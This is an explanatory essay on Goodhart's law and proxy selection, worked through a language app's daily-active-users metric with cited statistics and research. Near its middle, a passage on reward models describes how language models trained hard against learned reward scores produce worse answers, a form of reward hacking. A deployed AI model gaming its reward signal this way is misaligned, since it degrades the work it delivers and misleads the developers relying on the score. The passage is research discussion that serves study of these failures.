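The slope must be positive and constant. If it varied but stayed positive, the top scorer would still rank first, but the size of the discount would change. If the slope fell to zero, higher scores would no longer predict a higher goal value, and if it turned negative, they would predict a lower one. The slope must also be the same for every option, so estimates from tests with different amounts of noise need to be shrunk before they are compared.

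The slope at the top can be hard to check, as it is for earnings and intelligence. Lewis used this pair as an example, guessing that the very highest earners are 3 or 4 standard deviations above average in cognitive ability. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at only 1 standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Regression to the mean alone can't explain this, because in the normal model average ability would have kept rising with the wage score.

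*Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation*, a reply to the Swedish study, instead finds that the relationship gets steeper near the top. The result holds for standardised variables and for percentiles, whether the analysis predicts earnings from ability or ability from earnings. The shape of the top end is therefore unsettled, even though researchers have measured both quantities in large samples. A product team with a few hundred tests has much less data about its own extremes.

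The other two premises are that the team only selects among existing designs, without intervening to raise their scores, and that very large errors are rare.

### When the goal is a bundle

The blogger Scott Alexander applied Lewis's idea to happiness. Scandinavian countries come first when surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries come first when the question is about positive emotions, and African countries come first when it is about how meaningful people find their lives. Australia does very well when the measure is a low rate of depression.

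Alexander argues that people learn the word "happiness" from easy cases, in which all its ingredients lead to the same answer. A millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain, whichever ingredient matters most. Two people who learn the word this way can weight the ingredients differently without noticing, because they agree about nearly every case. Both would say that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea, but they may disagree about Costa Rica and Finland, since Costa Rica does better on positive emotion and Finland on how people rate their lives.

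The different winners fit Lewis's prediction for loosely correlated measures, but they are weak evidence for his account because unrelated or even opposed measures would also have different winners. The normal model makes a stronger prediction. If two measures have a correlation of 0.5, countries in the top 1% on one should average 1.33 standard deviations above the mean on the other. Testing this requires scores for all the countries, not only the winners.

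A more basic difference between happiness and Lewis's other examples is that the goal itself depends on how someone weighs the ingredients of happiness. A tennis player's results exist whether or not anyone measures their serve, so the serve is a proxy for something definite. With happiness, V has no definite value until someone chooses the weights, and neither does the error U − V. The argument for picking the top scorer therefore doesn't apply before then, because it isn't clear what the score should predict. Alexander came to doubt the comparison when he extended it to morality. People with an extremely strong grip still have fairly strong arms, but the outcome that one moral theory ranks highest may be abominable according to another.

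The app's goal is lasting value to users, which includes what they learn, how much they enjoy it and whether they would rather have spent the evening on something else. Fixing a crash helps with all three, so the team doesn't have to weigh them against each other. But the reminder that gets people to learn the most Spanish may also be the one that annoys them most. To decide whether it is the best of the hundred designs, the team has to decide how much annoyance the extra learning justifies, and more data on daily active users won't settle that.

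## When the proxy's errors have heavy tails

In the normal model, a design with a high DAU score is a good choice even though it is usually worth less than its score suggests, partly because very large errors almost never happen. They may be more common with real notifications. Most versions of an evening reminder differ only in wording or timing, so their errors are small, but a few may raise DAU enormously by nagging people until they open the app. Even a few such designs can make strong selection on DAU lose nearly all the value that milder selection would have gained.

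### One design in a hundred

Suppose the value V of the team's designs follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. (With the earlier figures, one unit is the value that 3,000 ordinary users per million get.) In 99% of designs, the error X has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The other 1% pester users, and their errors have mean 10 and standard deviation 5. On average, the pestering designs are as good for users as the rest, and the tests are so large that sampling noise is negligible.

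Across all the designs, the correlation between DAU and value is about 0.63, slightly higher than the 0.60 in the earlier example. The table shows what happens if the team keeps every design that scores above a threshold.

| Threshold for U | Designs above it | Share of those that pester | Their average V | Average V if no design pestered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 5% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 4.6% | 21% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
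| 3 | 1.3% | 72% | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 0.9% | 98% | 0.1 | 3.4 |

Selection works well up to a threshold of about 2, then quickly stops working. About one in 5,800 ordinary designs scores above 4, compared with 88% of the pestering ones. Nearly all the designs that score above 4 therefore do so because they pester, and their value is close to that of a design picked at random.

The overall correlation does not show this. If the errors were normally distributed and the correlation were still 0.63, the top 0.9% of designs by proxy score would have an average value of about 1.7 instead of 0.1.

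Testing more designs can also make the result worse, which never happens in the normal model. If the team launches the highest scorer of ten designs, that design's expected value is about 1.25. The expected value peaks at about 1.4 with 25 designs, then falls to 0.9 with 100 and 0.3 with 1,000, because a larger batch is more likely to include a design that pesters users.

The team might not foresee the problem. A record of 100 past designs has a 37% chance of containing no pestering ones, and in that case the correlation between DAU and value would be about 0.89.

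### Why large sums have different causes

When a design gets a very high score, either V and X are both fairly large or one of them is enormous. Which is more likely depends on how quickly extreme values become rare.

Suppose V and X are independent standard normals. A design can score above 6 because both parts exceed 3, which happens in about one design in 550,000, or because one part exceeds 6 on its own, which happens in only about one in 500 million. The first case is about 900 times more likely.

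Now suppose that each part has a 1/x³ chance of exceeding x, for any x above 1. This is a power law, a common kind of heavy-tailed distribution. A design could score above 100 because both parts exceed 50, which happens about six times in 100 billion, or because one part exceeds 100, which happens twice in a million. The single extreme is about 30,000 times more likely. If one part has a heavier tail than the other, that part will nearly always produce the extreme.

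The exponential distribution lies on the border between these cases. Each extra unit makes a value less likely by the same factor, so if both parts follow the same exponential distribution, every way of splitting a given total between them is equally likely.

### What happens in the limit

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about what happens as the threshold t rises. Both assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite average.

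If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal:

E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V]

The average value of the designs above the threshold returns to the average for all designs, so selection achieves nothing. The theorem requires X to be subexponential, which means that for a high enough threshold, the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely to exceed it as one error is. This is because the sum exceeds the threshold almost only when one of the two errors does so by itself, and there are two chances of that. The theorem also requires V to have a sufficiently lighter tail than X, so that for some power p above 1, t^p · Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

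This is because good designs are barely more likely than average ones to pass a high threshold. Suppose the chance of an error above x is again 1/x³, and the threshold is 100. A design with a V of 0 needs an error above 100, which has a chance of one in a million. An excellent design with a V of 2 needs an error above 98, which has a chance of 1.06 in a million. It is only 6% more likely to pass, and this advantage shrinks as the threshold rises.

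With standard normal errors and a threshold of 10, the excellent design would be about 80 million times more likely to pass than the average one. That is the situation in the other theorem. If the error's tail is light enough and V has no upper bound:

E[V | U > t] → ∞

Here "light enough" means that Pr(X > t + 1) / Pr(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, so an error that exceeds a very large t almost never exceeds t + 1. Normal errors meet this condition. Exponential errors count as light-tailed but don't meet it, because their ratio is constant. For example, if V is standard normal and X is exponential with an average of 1, the average value above the threshold levels off at 1.

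When the errors have heavy tails but are independent of V, selecting hard is no worse on average than picking designs at random, though Kwa and colleagues call this case "catastrophic Goodhart". A higher V always makes a design at least as likely to pass the threshold, so the average V above the threshold can't be lower than the average for all designs. The team still wastes its effort and gives up the gains it would have made by selecting less hard.

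The pestering example shows the limits of these theorems. Its error is a mixture of two normal distributions, which is strictly light-tailed, so the average value must eventually grow without limit as the threshold rises. The average falls to about 0.06 at a threshold of 5 and then starts to rise, but it doesn't return to its earlier peak of 1.56 until the threshold reaches about 50. Only about one design in 46 quadrillion scores that high, so for any number of designs a team could test, the error behaves as if it were heavy-tailed.

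DAU can't exceed the number of people who have the app, so its errors are bounded and can't strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues face the same problem with language models, which can produce only a finite number of texts of a given length. They treat an error as effectively heavy-tailed if it can get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its actual range. The same test seems right for a product team.

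### Weak, strong and benign forms

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further doesn't advance the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The law holds in its weak form if the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers is near zero, and in its strong form if that correlation is negative.

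The clearest weak case has a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an independent exponential error. As the score threshold rises, the average goal of the options that pass rises at first, then levels off short of its maximum. This happens because exponential errors are memoryless, so if an error is at least 5, its expected excess over 5 equals the expected size of any error. Once the threshold is above 1, every option needs some error to pass, and good options overshoot the threshold by as much as bad ones on average. Above 1, a higher score therefore gives no further information about the goal.

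If the error instead follows a power law, the strong form appears. When a power-law error exceeds a high threshold, it does so on average by an amount proportional to that threshold. Suppose the error's density falls with the fourth power of its size, and the threshold score is 10. An option with a goal value of 0 needs an error of at least 10 and overshoots by 5 on average, for a score of 15. An option with a goal value of 1 needs an error of only 9 and overshoots by 4.5 on average, for a score of 14.5. Among the options that pass, the worse ones therefore score higher on average. The correlation between measure and goal among these options can be as low as about −0.5, even if the two are almost perfectly correlated overall. As selection gets stricter, the average goal value of the selected options falls back to the average for all options, as in the theorem of Kwa and colleagues.

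The same paper estimates how selective one can safely be. The limit is the top 49% of options at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% at 0.99. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures assume a bounded goal and an independent power-law error. They are best read as orders of magnitude, because they come from a rule of thumb that holds for very small errors and leaves out a constant that depends on the shape of the error. The 49% is the least reliable, because at a correlation of 0.9 the error's standard deviation is almost half that of the goal.

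Other assumptions give very different answers. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, the paper's corresponding rule allows selection down to about the top one in 50 billion. If goal and error both follow power laws, the result depends on which has the heavier tail. If the goal does, the correlation among the top scorers goes to 1, so the measure gets better as selection gets stricter. If the error does, the reversal can still come very late. In one example with a very small error, it appears only at about the top one in four million. In numerical results for a bounded goal and a log-normal error, which is also heavy-tailed, the average goal rises, falls and then rises again to a higher peak, though the paper warns that these computations may be unreliable.

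Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a third form and change the definitions of the other two. In their benign form, the correlation among the top scorers goes to zero but the goal still rises towards its maximum. The normal model is the standard example. In their weak form, the average goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and in their strong form it falls to its minimum. The bounded goal with a power-law error counts as strong under the 2024 definition but only weak under the 2025 one, because the goal falls back to its average and no further.

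The newer definitions are more useful for deciding what to launch. A negative correlation among the top scorers shows that the team has selected too hard, but the team also needs to know how much value the selected designs still have.

### When error depends on value

Readers of an early version of the catastrophic Goodhart argument objected that a real proxy's errors are very unlikely to be independent of the goal. Writing U = V + X assumes nothing, but treating X as independent of V is a substantial assumption. Proxies often fail because they work in familiar conditions and break down in unfamiliar ones, which is unlike adding random noise. In the app, wearing people down with a notification until they open it probably both increases the error and lowers the value.

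Kwa and colleagues accept that independence "seems to be violated in practice". They assumed it to study the regressional effect alone, and to see whether selection could become useless even when nothing makes the proxy work against the goal. They also expected similar results under weaker assumptions, one candidate being that the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of V.

A counterexample shows that reducing a proxy's errors for some designs can lower the average value of the designs it selects. Suppose a design's true value, V, is standard normal, and the proxy is V plus an error. When V is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. For all other values of V, including those of the best designs, the error is exactly zero. Among designs with a proxy score above 4, V averages only about 0.32, compared with 0.98 if the error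 had a standard deviation of 2 for every design.

Scoring the best designs more accurately makes the outcome worse because errors can no longer raise their scores. A design with a V of 2 now scores exactly 2 and can't pass a threshold of 4, while a mediocre design with a big enough error can. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average V as 0, but it should be 1, because the mediocre designs that pass very high thresholds are mostly the best of their group, with a V close to 1. Their conclusion still holds, since the average still stops growing, whereas with independent errors it would grow without limit.

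The counterexample shows that the reassuring theorem is fragile. The theorem holds partly because its proxy overestimates very good designs as much as mediocre ones, and a team has no particular reason to expect a real proxy to do the same.

Dependence matters less when everything is normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that if V and X are jointly normal and average zero, then for high thresholds:

E[V | U > t] ≈ t · (Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2Cov(V, X))

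They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which keeps the fraction positive and the effect benign. The app's errors vary more than its values, with standard deviations of 4,000 and 3,000. If the two are independent, the fraction is 0.36, as before. A correlation of −0.5 between them reduces it to 0.23, and a correlation below −0.75 makes it negative, so that higher scores predict lower value. But DAU and value would then be negatively correlated across all designs, and the team could discover that from designs with ordinary scores.

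Selecting on the proxy can do harm when its errors are heavy-tailed and also depend on the true value. In the pestering example, suppose designs that pester users are worth one unit less to them, on average, than other designs. The average value of designs scoring above a threshold of 4 then falls from 0.1 to about −0.85, so launching a design at random would be better than launching one of these top scorers.

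In theory, the loss has no limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* constructs a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail gets heavier as the goal gets worse. Strict selection then favours the options whose errors have the heaviest tails, which are the worst options, and the average value of the goal among those selected falls towards minus infinity. Checking the error's average and variance would not reveal the problem.

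The paper also simulates a recommendation system whose users develop a taste for whatever it has already shown them, an effect the measure underestimates. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.8. The best version scores 56,539 on the goal, while the version with the highest score on the measure reaches only 986, less than 2% as much. The simulation is very simple, and the paper doesn't treat it as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows how a mistaken assumption about users can produce a large error in precisely the versions that score highest on the measure.

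An error with a lighter tail can sometimes do more harm than one with a heavier tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a goal that is never negative and averages 1, with a power-law error that tends to be large only when the goal is close to zero. Among options that score above a threshold t on the proxy, the average goal shrinks in proportion to 1/t^(b−1), where a larger b means a lighter tail. Raising the threshold tenfold therefore divides the average goal by about 100 if b is 3 and by about 10,000 if b is 5. With a lighter tail, a very large error is possible only if the goal is extremely small, so a high score is stronger evidence of a bad option. This is one constructed example, but it shows that predicting the harm from strong optimisation requires some knowledge of how the error and the goal are related, as well as how heavy the error's tail is.

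Reward models may illustrate the same point. A reward model learns from human judgements to score a language model's answers, and developers then train the language model to get high scores. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of two open-source reward models' scores. The first model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chatbot were roughly normally distributed. On random strings, the first model's results were ambiguous, but the second model's scores looked normal. A search for strings with unusually high scores found only small gains, though it could cover just a tiny fraction of possible strings. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

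Earlier experiments had nonetheless found that training too hard against small reward models eventually makes the answers worse. Light-tailed errors that are independent of an answer's true value can't explain that. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error depends on the true value, because some of the features that raise the score also make an answer worse.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue from this mathematics in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the conditions for a good outcome are too narrow to expect in practice, that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that developers of general-purpose AI should therefore limit how hard they optimise. The pestering example supports the second claim, since a team whose record contained no pestering designs could not calculate the breaking point. The theorems establish what follows from each kind of error,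 but how often each kind occurs is an empirical question, so they do not establish the paper's claim that harm is the likely default.

### When the outliers are real

Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, argue that the true effects of product changes can also be heavy-tailed, so that much of the gain from testing comes from rare, unpredictable successes. A product team that dismissed every extreme result as error would miss those successes.

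The main evidence is from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. An earlier draft of *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) analysed 1,466 experiments with an average of about 20 million users each. The main metric was the success rate, the share of searches in which users found what they were looking for. The measured effects had a standard deviation of 0.063%, but the middle half of them spanned only 0.036%, compared with 0.085% for a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. The largest effect was 1.525%, about 24 standard deviations from zero.

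They then estimated how heavy the tails of the true effects were, after allowing for noise. The tail coefficient was about 1.15 for the success rate and between 0.8 and 1.3 for three other short-run metrics. Effects above a given size are only twice as common as effects above double that size when the coefficient is 1, but sixteen times as common when it is 4.

Heavy-tailed effects change how a team should correct its estimates. Under a normal prior, every estimate from equally noisy tests shrinks towards the average by the same fraction. In *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) instead use a Student-t prior, a bell-shaped distribution with heavier tails. Their launch thresholds for a typical Bing test imply that a measured gain of 0.054% should shrink by four-fifths, to 0.01%, while a gain of 0.081% should shrink by less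 than two-fifths, to 0.05%. A normal prior with roughly the same mean and variance as the Bing data would cut both by about three-fifths, so it would shrink small gains too little and large ones too much. They also cite evidence of heavy-tailed effects at Facebook and eBay.

*Better Priors for Bayesian Analysis of A/B Testing* (2026) suggests that a mixture may fit better than a single distribution, with most changes producing small improvements and a few producing large ones. The designs in the pestering example have the same two-part structure, but a few of them have enormous errors rather than large improvements.

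Heavy-tailed effects also change how many ideas a team should test. In the Bing estimates, a test with one million users captures about 75% of the value of a test with 20 million, because even the smaller test can detect a huge effect. Azevedo and colleagues calculated that testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users would raise the gain by about 18%. Value has the heavier tail there, so a larger search finds more of the rare successes. In the pestering example, where error has the heavier tail, going from 25 designs to 1,000 reduced the winner's expected value by more than three-quarters, because the larger search found more of the rare failures that look like successes.

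The sampling noise in a large A/B test is an average over many people, so it is close to normal. If true effects on the metric are heavy-tailed, an extreme measurement is therefore nearly all true effect. But when a design greatly increases DAU by pestering people, that true effect is nearly all mismatch between DAU and value.

Some extreme results are false effects caused by faults in the experiment, such as a failure to assign users at random. These faults can make normal data look heavy-tailed. Azevedo and colleagues removed every experiment that showed signs of such faults, but couldn't be sure they had caught them all. They also warn against applying the Bing results to smaller or newer products.

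Bing's long-run metrics measure users' overall engagement over a longer period, and Bing's engineers consider them more important than the success rate. Their tail coefficients were about 4, so very large effects seem to be much rarer on these metrics than on the short-run ones. If the short-run metric is the proxy and the long-run metric is the goal, the error would have a heavier tail than the goal, which is the unfavourable case. The evidence for this is thin, however. For one of the two long-run metrics, the measured effects had a standard deviation of 0.158%, equal to the average standard error, so nearly all the variation could have been noise. The average experiment also lasted only 11 days, which is very little time for a change in long-run engagement to appear.

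## How it differs from other ways a measure fails

In the examples so far, the app team only chose among designs by their DAU scores, and nobody tried to fool the team. Measures also fail when people push them beyond familiar conditions (extremal), act to raise them (causal), or cheat (adversarial). Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) give a simple model of all four kinds, including the regressional one, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

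Basketball can illustrate all four kinds of failure. In the regressional case, a seven-footer chosen at random is probably a good player but not good enough for the NBA.

### Extremal Goodhart

In extremal Goodhart, very high proxy scores occur under conditions where the proxy and the goal are no longer related in the way people had observed. Among ordinary basketball players, for example, greater height tends to go with greater ability, but this trend would have been a poor guide to the ability of Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 metres). His height was caused by a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet.

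Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. One is a change in regime:

V = U + x if U ≤ a, but V = U + y if U > a

The goal differs from the proxy by x at scores below a, and by a different amount, y, at scores above it. Wadlow fits this model, because a different process made him tall. A wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for also fits. The other way is model insufficiency, where one relationship holds throughout but people have learned only a simplified version of it. A straight line may fit a curve well over the range they observed and badly outside it.

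Garrabrant also gives a purely mathematical example. A proxy and a goal are normally distributed and positively correlated, but when they are plotted against each other, only points inside a large circle centred on the average are possible. Someone who draws a few of these points and keeps the one with the highest proxy score will usually get a good goal value too. With more and more draws, the chosen point approaches the point on the circle with the highest proxy score, where the goal is only average.

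The table works this out for a correlation of 0.8 and a circle with a radius of 3, with both variables in standard deviations.

| Proxy score | Share of points that score higher | Average goal at that score | Average goal with no circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2.0 | 1.2% | 1.44 | 1.60 |
| 2.5 | 1 in 1,800 | 1.28 | 2.00 |
| 2.9 | 1 in 1.1 million | 0.58 | 2.32 |
| 3.0 | None | 0 | 2.40 |

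The average goal peaks at about 1.45, near a proxy score of 2.1, then falls back to zero. The circle removes less than 3% of the points and leaves a correlation of 0.77 among the rest, so the fall is hard to predict from the overall correlation. Without the circle, the goal keeps rising but still falls short of the proxy, and this shortfall is the regressional effect.

In practice the limit may come from scarce resources. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the example of someone who values happiness (x) and beauty (y) equally, so the true value is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best feasible outcome is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Someone who can measure only happiness, and maximises it, ends up with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. That total is lower than if they had started with 3 of each, but slightly higher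 than if they had started with 2 of each. Maximising the incomplete proxy drives the neglected feature to its minimum here, but whether that does harm overall depends on the starting point and on how low the minimum is.

*Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. A team can estimate the regressional discount from ordinary cases, but those cases may contain no sign of an extremal failure, so one can occur with little or no warning.

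The border between regressional and extremal failure isn't always clear. In the earlier example with 1% of pestering designs, the team only selects, and the errors are independent of value, so the failure is regressional by definition. But Manheim and Garrabrant describe a related extremal failure, model insufficiency, in which people overlook a cause of the proxy that doesn't follow the distribution they had assumed for the error. The example would fit that description if the team had assumed normal errors, so the label depends partly on what the team believed, although the loss is the same either way.

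### Causal Goodhart

In causal Goodhart, someone acts to raise the proxy, and the action breaks the connection between the proxy and the goal. For example, a college coach in the early 1900s might notice that taller players are better and put the whole team in high heels. The players would be three inches taller, but they would run more slowly and hurt their feet more often.

High heels are an example of what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, in which someone sets the proxy directly without changing anything else. A teacher who changes students' grades does the same thing. The grades go up although nobody has learned anything, and they become a worse guide to which students have learned the material.

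The action can also change a shared cause of the proxy and the goal. For example, students' scores on two tests may be correlated partly because some students are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, both scores may rise, but the correlation between them will probably fall because test-taking skill now varies less. In other cases, the goal affects the proxy only through an intermediate step. If someone fixes that step at a high value, the proxy rises but the goal doesn't, and the two become independent.

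One can test for the causal kind by selecting only cases that already have a high proxy score and doing nothing to raise it. If the failure is causal, it disappears. A scout who picks the tallest people available, in their usual shoes, may still be disappointed, but height will predict ability among those people as well as it did before. The coach's trouble comes from using heels to raise the players' measured height.

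For the app, the test compares people who opened it without a reminder with people who opened it only because of one. In the earlier example, the reminder's 2,000 extra users got as much value as 800 ordinary users, or 0.4 times as much each on average. DAU would have been a fair guide to value if the team had simply counted the people who came of their own accord, but the reminder made it a worse guide.

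The test assumes that selecting doesn't itself change anything. That is reasonable for a scout with a tape measure, but less reasonable for an engineer who compares rocket designs by launching them, since enough launches could leave debris that endangers later ones. Similarly, if a team tries a hundred notifications on the same users, those users may stop reading notifications.

A mistaken belief about causes leads to causal Goodhart only when somebody intervenes on the basis of that belief. Suppose a scout believes that height directly produces skill, when a third factor produces both. If the scout only selects players, Manheim and Garrabrant would classify any resulting failure as regressional or extremal. Causal Goodhart can also happen without a mistaken belief. A builder may fully understand how wind speed affects a windmill's output and still find that a large number of windmills slows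 the wind.

### Adversarial Goodhart

In adversarial Goodhart, someone with a different goal exploits the proxy. For example, NBA hopefuls sometimes exaggerate their height because scouts prefer tall players. One player told a reporter in 2003 that he had asked Stanford's team publicist to list him at seven feet before his junior season, and that he had been listed at that height ever since. *Embedded Agency* notes that people who cite Goodhart's remark most often have this kind in mind.

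Manheim and Garrabrant's first model has two selectors. Suppose a scout picks players by height, which is U = V + X, where V is ability and X is the part of height that ability doesn't account for. A sports agent knows this and wants to place the clients who pay the highest commission. If W is a client's commission relative to the average, the agent draws up a shortlist by:

W × X

A client can score well on this in two ways. Some pay a high commission and are taller than their ability would suggest. Others pay a low commission and are shorter than their ability would suggest, and they score well because multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one. When the scout picks the tallest clients, most of the second group drop out. The scout is left mostly with clients who are worse than their height suggests and pay the agent a high commission.

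If W and X are independent and X averages zero, W is uncorrelated with the agent's measure across all the clients, and correlated with it only among the tall ones. The agent hasn't lied about anyone's height, and relies partly on the scout's own rule to produce the correlation.

The second model involves an incentive. When an organisation pays people for a high proxy score, their goal becomes W + U, their original goal plus the proxy. They may then find a way to raise U that the organisation hadn't considered. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after a story that the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. (The story may not be true.)

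An adversary usually works through the other three mechanisms. The sports agent makes the regressional effect worse, and the cobra breeders intervene on the proxy. One case can therefore belong to two kinds, because the adversarial kind is defined by who causes the failure and the others by how it happens.

### Sorting the notification example

When the app team tests a hundred notification designs and launches the one with the most daily active users, that design's shortfall on the actual goal is regressional. It would occur even if nobody had tried to make the designs score well.

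When a push notification gets someone to open the app, clear the badge and leave, the failure is causal, because the notification makes them open the app without making them want a lesson. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives a similar example from schools. Measuring attendance may fill the classroom, but nothing is gained if the extra students sleep through the class.

The same empty opens can count as causal or regressional, depending on whether one compares users or designs. Across users, the push breaks the link between opening the app and wanting a lesson, which is causal. Across designs, empty opens are part of each design's error X, and picking the design with the highest DAU tends to pick one with a large X, which is regressional. The two descriptions are compatible, but the causal one suggests changing what the push does, while the regressional one suggests discounting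 the winning design's score.

Sending far more notifications than the team has ever tested is an example of extremal Goodhart. Suppose each daily reminder raises DAU by 1,000 users per million, but the value of n reminders a day is 1,000n − 100n². One reminder is then worth 900 and two are worth 1,600, so value tracks DAU fairly well in the team's tests. A straight line through those two results predicts that ten reminders will be worth 7,200. In fact, ten reminders raise DAU by 10,000 users per million but are worth nothing, because the squared term, which was small at one or two reminders, cancels all the gains.

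If the company ties bonuses to DAU, product teams may learn to game it, which is adversarial Goodhart. A team could send a reminder at five to midnight so that one short session counts towards two days, or argue for a looser definition of "active". This can happen without dishonesty, since a manager who keeps getting rewarded for certain kinds of design may propose more of them.

*Embedded Agency* suggests that the kinds of Goodhart failure tend to appear in a rough order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. It seems doubtful that the adversarial kind comes last in a company, where a bonus can lead people to game the measure within a quarter, long before anyone sends users ten reminders a day. The order makes more sense for adversaries that wait until testing is over, or that only a very powerful search would find.

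Distinguishing the kinds matters because they call for different remedies. For the regressional kind, a Bayesian estimate corrects the forecast and can occasionally improve the choice too. *Embedded Agency* describes a goal with a standard deviation of 1 and a proxy that is always exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. An option that scores 9 is almost certainly worth −1, while one that scores −8 is almost certainly worth 2, so the option with the lower score is better. In principle, a Bayesian estimate also addresses the extremal kind, but only if the prior already allows for conditions that nobody has seen.

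Manheim's essay *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* argues that people can manage the regressional and extremal kinds by limiting how hard they optimise and checking the results from outside. It considers causal failures harder to avoid through care, because the action changes the system and the damage may appear only after a long delay. Its example is people killing birds that eat crops, overlooking that the birds also eat other pests. An A/B test reduces this problem for the app because it measures what a notification causes, but a short test would still miss delayed effects. Manheim's later paper suggests countering people who game a measure by keeping it secret, adding randomness to it, or choosing it after the fact.

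### Is it really Goodhart's law?

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to Garrabrant's list, argues that the regressional kind doesn't belong on it. The argument runs as follows.

1. Goodhart's law states either that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, or that a statistical regularity collapses under pressure.
2. Suppose a proxy and a goal are imperfectly correlated, the goal rises on average with the proxy throughout, and none of the other three kinds applies. Height and basketball are like this over the ordinary range.
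3. The proxy was decent but imperfect before anyone optimised it, and it is no worse at the upper end. A seven-footer is still better on average than someone who is six foot three.
4. The measure therefore hasn't ceased to be a good one, and the regularity hasn't collapsed.
5. So either the regressional kind isn't Goodhart's law, or the law needs a broader definition.

The essay considers two broader definitions. The first covers any case in which optimising an imperfect proxy often fails, and the second covers only failures beyond the unavoidable error of an imperfect correlation. The essay prefers the second because "Goodhart" suggests that something has gone unexpectedly wrong. It concedes that the regressional kind might still deserve to be included if people underestimate how far highly correlated variables diverge at the extremes.

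Manheim replied in December 2019, mostly by pointing to earlier work, and in effect rejected the third premise. His paper with Garrabrant defines a Goodhart effect as a "collapse of the statistical relationship" between goal and proxy, so the regressional case doesn't meet their own definition if nothing collapses. His fullest answer is in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, where he argues that a metric inevitably becomes less closely correlated with the goal once people use it, for example by looking only at cases with high values.

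The objector had already mentioned in passing that a correlation usually falls when the range narrows, but doubted that Garrabrant meant this.

In the normal model, the disagreement is about what "relationship" means. Restriction of range weakens the correlation among the top scorers, as Manheim's account requires, but leaves the slope unchanged, as the objection requires. The objection seems stronger, because the correlation also falls in a narrow band in the middle of the range, where nobody is optimising anything.

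The second premise is less secure because it assumes that a higher proxy score always means a higher expected goal, which is false in some regressional cases. When errors are heavy-tailed and independent of value, a team that only selects among designs and faces no adversary can still reach scores at which average value has fallen back to that of a random design, so the regularity does collapse under pressure. Someone could keep the objection by moving these cases to the extremal kind, but they would then be separating two outcomes of the same equation by the shape of the error.

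Other definitions separate these failures differently. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* looks for a common pattern in them, from government to evolution, and describes a pressure that "pushes the proxy away from the goal". The paper counts selection as a form of optimisation, but its description doesn't obviously fit picking from a fixed list, which leaves every option unchanged.

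The choice of definition can affect how hard a team optimises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, which judges the law by the correlation among the top scorers, gives a rough rule for normal errors. The law does not hold as long as the share of options kept is larger than:

exp(−1 / (2ε²))

Here ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. For a proxy with a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about the top 12%. In the normal model, stricter selection keeps raising the average goal beyond this limit, so a team should keep selecting but discount the scores. Stopping there would give up a lot of value. If the average goal has stopped rising, as it does beyond a score of about 2.1 in the circle example, discounting the scores isn't enough and the team should select less strictly.

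## How well daily use stands for value to users

The correlations of 0.5 and 0.6 between DAU and value in the earlier examples were invented. Real evidence on the link is indirect. Researchers have paid people to leave a platform or use it less, and have asked them what they thought of the posts it showed them. Most of these studies recorded minutes of use, not days. They show that use and value can diverge, and that people get considerable value from apps they say they overuse. None of them reports a correlation between DAU and value across the kind of changes a product team tests.

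### Why return visits carry information

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop of academic researchers and staff from seven large platforms. They distinguish engagement, which is an action on a single item, such as a click or a like, from retention, which measures "the active choice to use the platform" and includes DAU. A misleading headline can get a click immediately, but it adds to the next day's DAU only if it leaves the reader willing to come back.

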